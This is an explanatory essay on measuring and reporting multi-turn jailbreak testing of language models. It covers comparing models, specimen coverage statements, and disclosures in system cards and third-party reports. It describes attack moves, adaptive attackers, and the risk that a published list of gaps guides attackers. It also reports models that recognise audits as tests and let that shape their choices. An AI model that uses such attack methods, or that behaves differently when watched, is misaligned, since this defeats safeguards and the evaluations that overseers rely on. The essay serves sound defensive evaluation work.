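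Zhang and colleagues found no such bias. Their multi-turn tests also include replies from the models used to build them, but in a check with one attack method and four small models, attacks worked about as well on other models as on the one they came from. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compared average success rates, and changes to individual results can cancel out in an average. In *TurnFlow*, replaying conversations only lowered the overall pass rate from 36.5% to 35.0%. Borrowed scripts may therefore be good enough for comparing averages over many tests, but they are a poor basis for saying that one model fails on a particular path and another doesn't.

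Regularly replacing the scripts reduces staleness. Zhang and colleagues run existing attack methods on a few small open models, keep the prompts that break most of them, and use them to test other models. When they built a second set without any prompts from the first, the two sets ordered only four of the 45 pairs of models differently. They also found that the strongest prompts aren't always the best for comparing models. One set broke the models 82% of the time on average but clearly separated only 71% of the pairs, while a more balanced set broke them 73% of the time and separated 84%.

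Adaptive testers are more realistic because they respond to the model's replies, as a person would. *AMT-X* argues that fixed single-turn tests make models easy to compare but systematically understate the risk from adaptive attackers. But adaptive testers give each model a different test, and the result depends on the attacker as well as the target. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, so he describes his comparison as one between target-attacker pairs and trusts the direction of the differences more than their size.

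### A procedure for comparing two models

1. **Freeze the graph.** Choose the moves, wordings, judge and weights before testing either model, and keep the wordings private. Use the same system prompt, tools and temperature for both models, and record their versions.
2. **Equalise the budgets.** Set the same limits on turns, retries, restarts and deleted exchanges. *MT-JailBench* allows at most three retries per turn, ten interactions in total and no restarts, and several attackers do much worse under these limits than under their own.
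3. **Report each transition.** Give the number of failures and trials for each model, mark states that a model never reached, and have people check the judge on both models' replies.
4. **Reweight.** Calculate both scores with the same weights, and say how far the weights would have to change to reverse the order.
5. **Report adaptive results separately.** Name the attacker, the judge and the budget, and don't average these results with the scripted ones.

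Most teams can compare overall scores but not individual transitions. Reliably telling a 10% failure rate from a 12% one takes about 3,800 trials on each model by the usual statistical standards, and telling 2% from 3% takes about as many. A team with 50 trials per transition can detect only large differences. For the other transitions, it should report that it found no clear difference rather than rank the models.

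*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) is a good example of the last step. It reports fixed benchmarks and red teaming separately, and for the adaptive multi-turn attacks it names the attacking model, the judge and the limit of 20 turns. It also states that the red-teaming figures are the share of attacks that *failed*, the opposite of the convention in its benchmark table. If the scripts and the adaptive tester rank two models differently, the team should publish both rankings and look for the cause. One model may have been trained on something close to the scripts, or the adaptive tester may have used moves that aren't in the graph.

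## Writing and checking a coverage statement

A coverage statement is a short record, published with the test results, of what the testers tried, how often, on which system, and what they left out. Without one, a reader can't distinguish a model that resisted a thorough test from one that hardly anyone tested. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards (the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model), similarly argues that an outside reader should be able to trace a path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the developer's safeguards, and then to some account of the remaining risk.

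For multi-turn tests, the reader needs to know at least the reference set, the attacker's budget, the judge and its error rate, the model's configuration, and the untested areas.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out within two days of each other in September. The OpenAI card has a section on multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals over several turns. The Anthropic card describes its multi-turn findings in words in the executive summary.

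| | OpenAI, multi-turn section | Anthropic, executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | None; the attackers come from internal red-teaming exercises | Broad topics, such as user wellbeing |
| Budget | Results by number of attempts; no turn limit in the text | None |
| Judge | What counts as harmful, but not who decides or how often they are wrong | None |
| Configuration | The model without production safeguards | Mythos 5.1, and the model on claude.ai with its system prompt |
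| Untested areas | A note that the test measures only one layer of protection | None |

Readers can't use the columns to rank the companies, because one is based on a full section and the other on a summary. Anthropic's card also has about three pages of multi-turn results and a section on possible blind spots in its automated behavioural audit.

OpenAI's test is strong because its attackers adapt to the model's replies and its scoring is strict. OpenAI kept these attackers out of the model's training, so the model could not have learned to resist them there. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which makes the score hard to interpret without the budget. But the test comes with no list of approaches, so a reader can't tell whether the attackers tried many or repeated the same few.

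Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing, "with some differences". Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and most people can use only Fable, which blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity. The system prompt on claude.ai improved the results further. Anthropic found the same for Claude Opus 5 when it compared claude.ai with the API (the interface for software developers) without a system prompt. A company that builds its own product on the API should therefore not assume it will get the claude.ai result.

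Anthropic also reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". The summary gives no denominator for this claim, so readers have to turn to the later sections on internal and external testing of the safeguards to learn how thorough the search was.

Reference sets also change between cards. Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to follow new threats, and added a set about elections for Opus 5. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest scores, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Both companies are right to update their tests, and both rerun some older models on the new versions, which keeps those comparisons valid. Scores taken from two separate cards may not be comparable.

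Even the headings for multi-turn results vary between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October 7 update, has a separate entry for multi-turn jailbreaks in its contents list. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 19 days later for another model, lists only a general entry for jailbreaks, which may include the multi-turn results. Readers would not have to guess if reports used a fixed heading for these results, with "not tested" under it where necessary.

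Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, describes where the reference set came from. The company chose its scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and calls its estimates of the harm "highly uncertain". The reference set covers harms but doesn't list the ways a conversation could lead to them.

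### What independent evaluators disclose

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a multi-turn test of how models respond to users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and looked for 14 behaviours. Readers can use these figures as a denominator and to estimate the effort per variant, which was about 650 conversations if Transluce divided them evenly. Three developers also gave Transluce special access to study how the APIs that evaluators usually test differ from the chat apps that people use. The simulated users were distressed people rather than attackers, but the same information would be just as useful in a red teaming report.

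SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a coverage statement should include the configuration and the date. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested several variants of the model with different safeguards. An early variant, with the separate biological classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused from the start. Someone who read only that "GPT-6.2 Astra was tested before release" could not tell whether the tested variant refused almost none of these requests or all of them.

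### What penetration testers have to report

Penetration testing has had written guidance on this for much longer. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) recommends a repeatable, documented method and a log of what the testers do. It also recommends combining techniques, because no single technique gives a full picture of an organisation's security. In a bulletin about the guide, NIST (2008) adds that an assessment plan should cover goals, scope, requirements, team roles and limitations.

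Bright Defense's *What is a Penetration Testing Report?* is more specific, though it comes from a company that sells security services. The scope should list the systems, user roles, supplied passwords, dates and techniques that the client authorised. The report should then list excluded systems and limitations separately. Most of the company's examples have an equivalent in conversational testing:

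| Limitation in a penetration test | Equivalent in a conversation |
|---|---|
| A system was unavailable | The model never gave the reply needed to reach a state |
| The testers had no password | The testers had no access to the tools or the system prompt |
| The environment was unstable | The developer changed the model during the test |
| The client prohibited a type of test | The developer's terms ruled out a topic or suspended the account |

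An exclusion is a decision made before testing, while a limitation may appear only once testing has started. Someone planning the next test needs to know which one caused a gap, because an excluded area needs a new decision about whether to test it, but a state that testers couldn't reach may need only a different approach or a larger budget.

Penetration testers can describe their scope with a list of addresses, but a conversational red team has to define its moves and states in the coverage statement.

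### A specimen statement

The following statement is for an invented test of an invented model, using the graph with eight moves, three grades and five turns.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, version of 2 November, standard system prompt |
| Testing dates | 3 to 14 November |
| Graph | Version 1.2: eight moves, up to five turns |
| State summary | Last move and grade of the reply (refusal, partial or full compliance) |
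| Criterion, chosen before testing | Ordered pairs of moves |
| Pairs tried | 60 of 64 (94%) |
| Pairs not tried | The four that use only persona and fictional setting, left out through an error in the sampling program |
| States never reached | 2 of 16: partial compliance with an oversized request (0 of 1,480 replies) and refusal of a harmless question (0 of 1,510 replies) |
| Budget | 2,400 conversations, with moves and wordings drawn at random by a published rule |
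| Trials per transition | 6 to 190, counting a move after a refusal separately from the same move after partial compliance |
| Bounds | Failure rate below 5% for 71 transitions, each at 95% confidence taken separately; as high as 39% for the least tested |
| Judge | A language model. It flagged 40 replies as failures, and people confirmed 31. People checked 300 other replies and found no missed failures |
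| Adaptive testing | One automated attacker (400 conversations) and two people (20 hours). Three more failures, one from a move outside the graph. Not used in the bounds |
| Exclusions | Languages other than English, images and audio, conversations over five turns, tools, memory between conversations |
| Awareness of being tested | Not measured |

The figure of 94% is correct, but it hides differences in the evidence. The team should record each of the graph's 128 combinations of a state and a next move (two for each pair) under one of four entries:

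| Entry | Combinations | What the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| Not tried | 8 | Nothing |
| Tried without reaching | 16 | The state is rare or impossible on this version, so nobody could test what follows it |
| Tried without failure | 99 | The failure rate has an upper limit, which depends on the number of trials |
| Failure found | 5 | The model can fail here, at roughly the measured rate |

A report that listed only the failures would imply that the model passed on 123 of 128 combinations, or 96%. The team has good evidence of a pass for 71 of the 128, or 55%. Another 28 had no failures but fewer than 59 trials each, with as few as six in one case. The 16 combinations that nobody reached also need monitoring, because an update that makes the model slightly more willing to answer oversized requests would make eight of them reachable at once.

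The entry for the judge is easy to skip but probably matters most here. Finding no missed failures in 300 replies is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%. The model gave about 12,000 replies, so the judge could have missed up to about 120 failures, almost four times as many as the team confirmed. The team could reduce this uncertainty with little extra work by having people check more replies, starting with the transitions that would do the most harm.

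Some of the exclusions are large. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, or around ten turns, which is twice the limit in the specimen. If a developer's users have long conversations, this statement covers only the start of them.

The last entry is there because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Those transcripts come from an audit of the model's own conduct, so the percentages may not apply to jailbreak tests.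 A red team that hasn't looked for the effect should still say so in its coverage statement, as this one did.

### Checking someone else's claim

A reader who sees a claim such as "95% coverage" or "no serious jailbreaks found" can check it in five steps.

1. **Find the denominator.** Look for a list of moves, pairs or topics, or for a stated number of attempts. If there is none, treat the claim as a description of effort. It may still be true, and the effort may have been large, but nobody can calculate what the testers left out.

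2. **Ask who chose it.** A developer that picks its own reference set can leave out its weak areas without lying. Outside evaluators have constraints too, and the good ones disclose them. METR (2026), in a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement, that it used API access and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Those tests concerned the model's ability to do AI research, but a red team could copy the note almost word for word.

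3. **Look for repeats.** Divide the number of trials by the number of cells, then look for the smallest count, since an average can hide cells with one attempt. Check that the wordings varied too.

4. **Look for adaptive testing.** A fixed list of prompts measures resistance to that list. The report should name the attacker, the budget and whether the developer had trained the model against that attacker. If adaptive testing found failures that the fixed tests missed, the coverage figure is probably flattering.

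5. **Ask what has changed since.** METR made its observations on September 23 and published them on November 9, and it identifies the early snapshot that it tested. The September cards aged quickly as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out ten weeks after the card for version 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A change to the system prompt or the safeguards may come with no announcement at all.

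OpenAI begins the GPT-6 Astra card with a dated change log, which makes the fifth check easier. The log includes a correction to some health results, made after OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the test. A coverage statement should have a similar log, because errors such as the four missing pairs in the specimen are often discovered after publication.

### Whether a published list of gaps helps attackers

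Some entries in a coverage statement are much riskier to publish than others. A developer might reasonably refuse to publish any of them, because attackers could use a list of untested routes to decide where to start. But knowing that nobody tried a persona followed by a fictional setting saves an attacker very little, since 16 conversations are enough to try all 64 pairs. The five combinations that produced failures are more sensitive, especially with their success rates attached, and the wording of the successful messages is more sensitive still.

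The team can disclose in tiers. The public gets the denominators, the totals under each entry, the bounds and the exclusions. The developer and an outside auditor also get the full table of 128 combinations, and only the people who repair and retest the model get the transcripts. Details of a failure can move to the public tier after the repair. SecureBio followed a similar order with GPT-6.2 Astra. It gave OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and publicly described the missing refusals on December 2, by which time the updated variant was refusing every request on that benchmark.

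Companies already publish redacted documents, such as Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which includes a section on the scope of its redactions. But the public can't check what is in a private tier, so a developer could hide an embarrassing result there by calling it dangerous. An auditor with the full table should therefore publicly confirm that the published totals match it, and say whether anything left out would change a reader's view of the model.

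This doesn't settle every case, because some weaknesses have no quick repair and a developer could keep the details private indefinitely. Agreeing on a publication date in advance, with extensions that the auditor has to approve, seems better than leaving the decision to the developer each time.

### Whether a coverage target invites shallow tests

The other objection is that once buyers or regulators ask for a coverage figure, teams will produce the figure and neglect the testing. Security vendors' use of ATT&CK percentages in advertising suggests this would happen. If the criterion is ordered pairs, a team could reach 100% in an afternoon with 16 low-effort conversations.

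A 5% bound needs 59 trials per pair, and requiring that many would raise the minimum to 944 conversations. A team could still meet any minimum number with weak messages, and a rule about quality would need somebody to judge them.

That is the best reason for an outside audit. After the team submits its statement, the auditor picks some of the "tried without failure" entries at random and tests them with new wordings. Suppose 20 of the 99 entries in the specimen rest on weak messages. A random sample of ten entries has about a 91% chance of including at least one of those 20. Testing ten entries 59 times each takes at least 148 conversations, a small fraction of the original 2,400. If an entry fails at a rate well above its stated bound, the team should withdraw it and recheck others that used the same wordings.

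An audit won't catch everything, since the auditor may also write weak attack messages or depend on the developer for future access. Disclosing pay and editing rights, as METR does, helps readers judge how much that dependence matters. Weak messages are harder to assess, and a few hours of testing by a skilled human attacker is probably the best check.

Buyers and regulators could also avoid much of the pressure by requiring a completed statement instead of setting a percentage. They could set a minimum number of trials for every entry marked "tried without failure" and let teams leave other entries marked "not tried" without penalty. Teams would then have less reason to run worthless tests just to fill cells.
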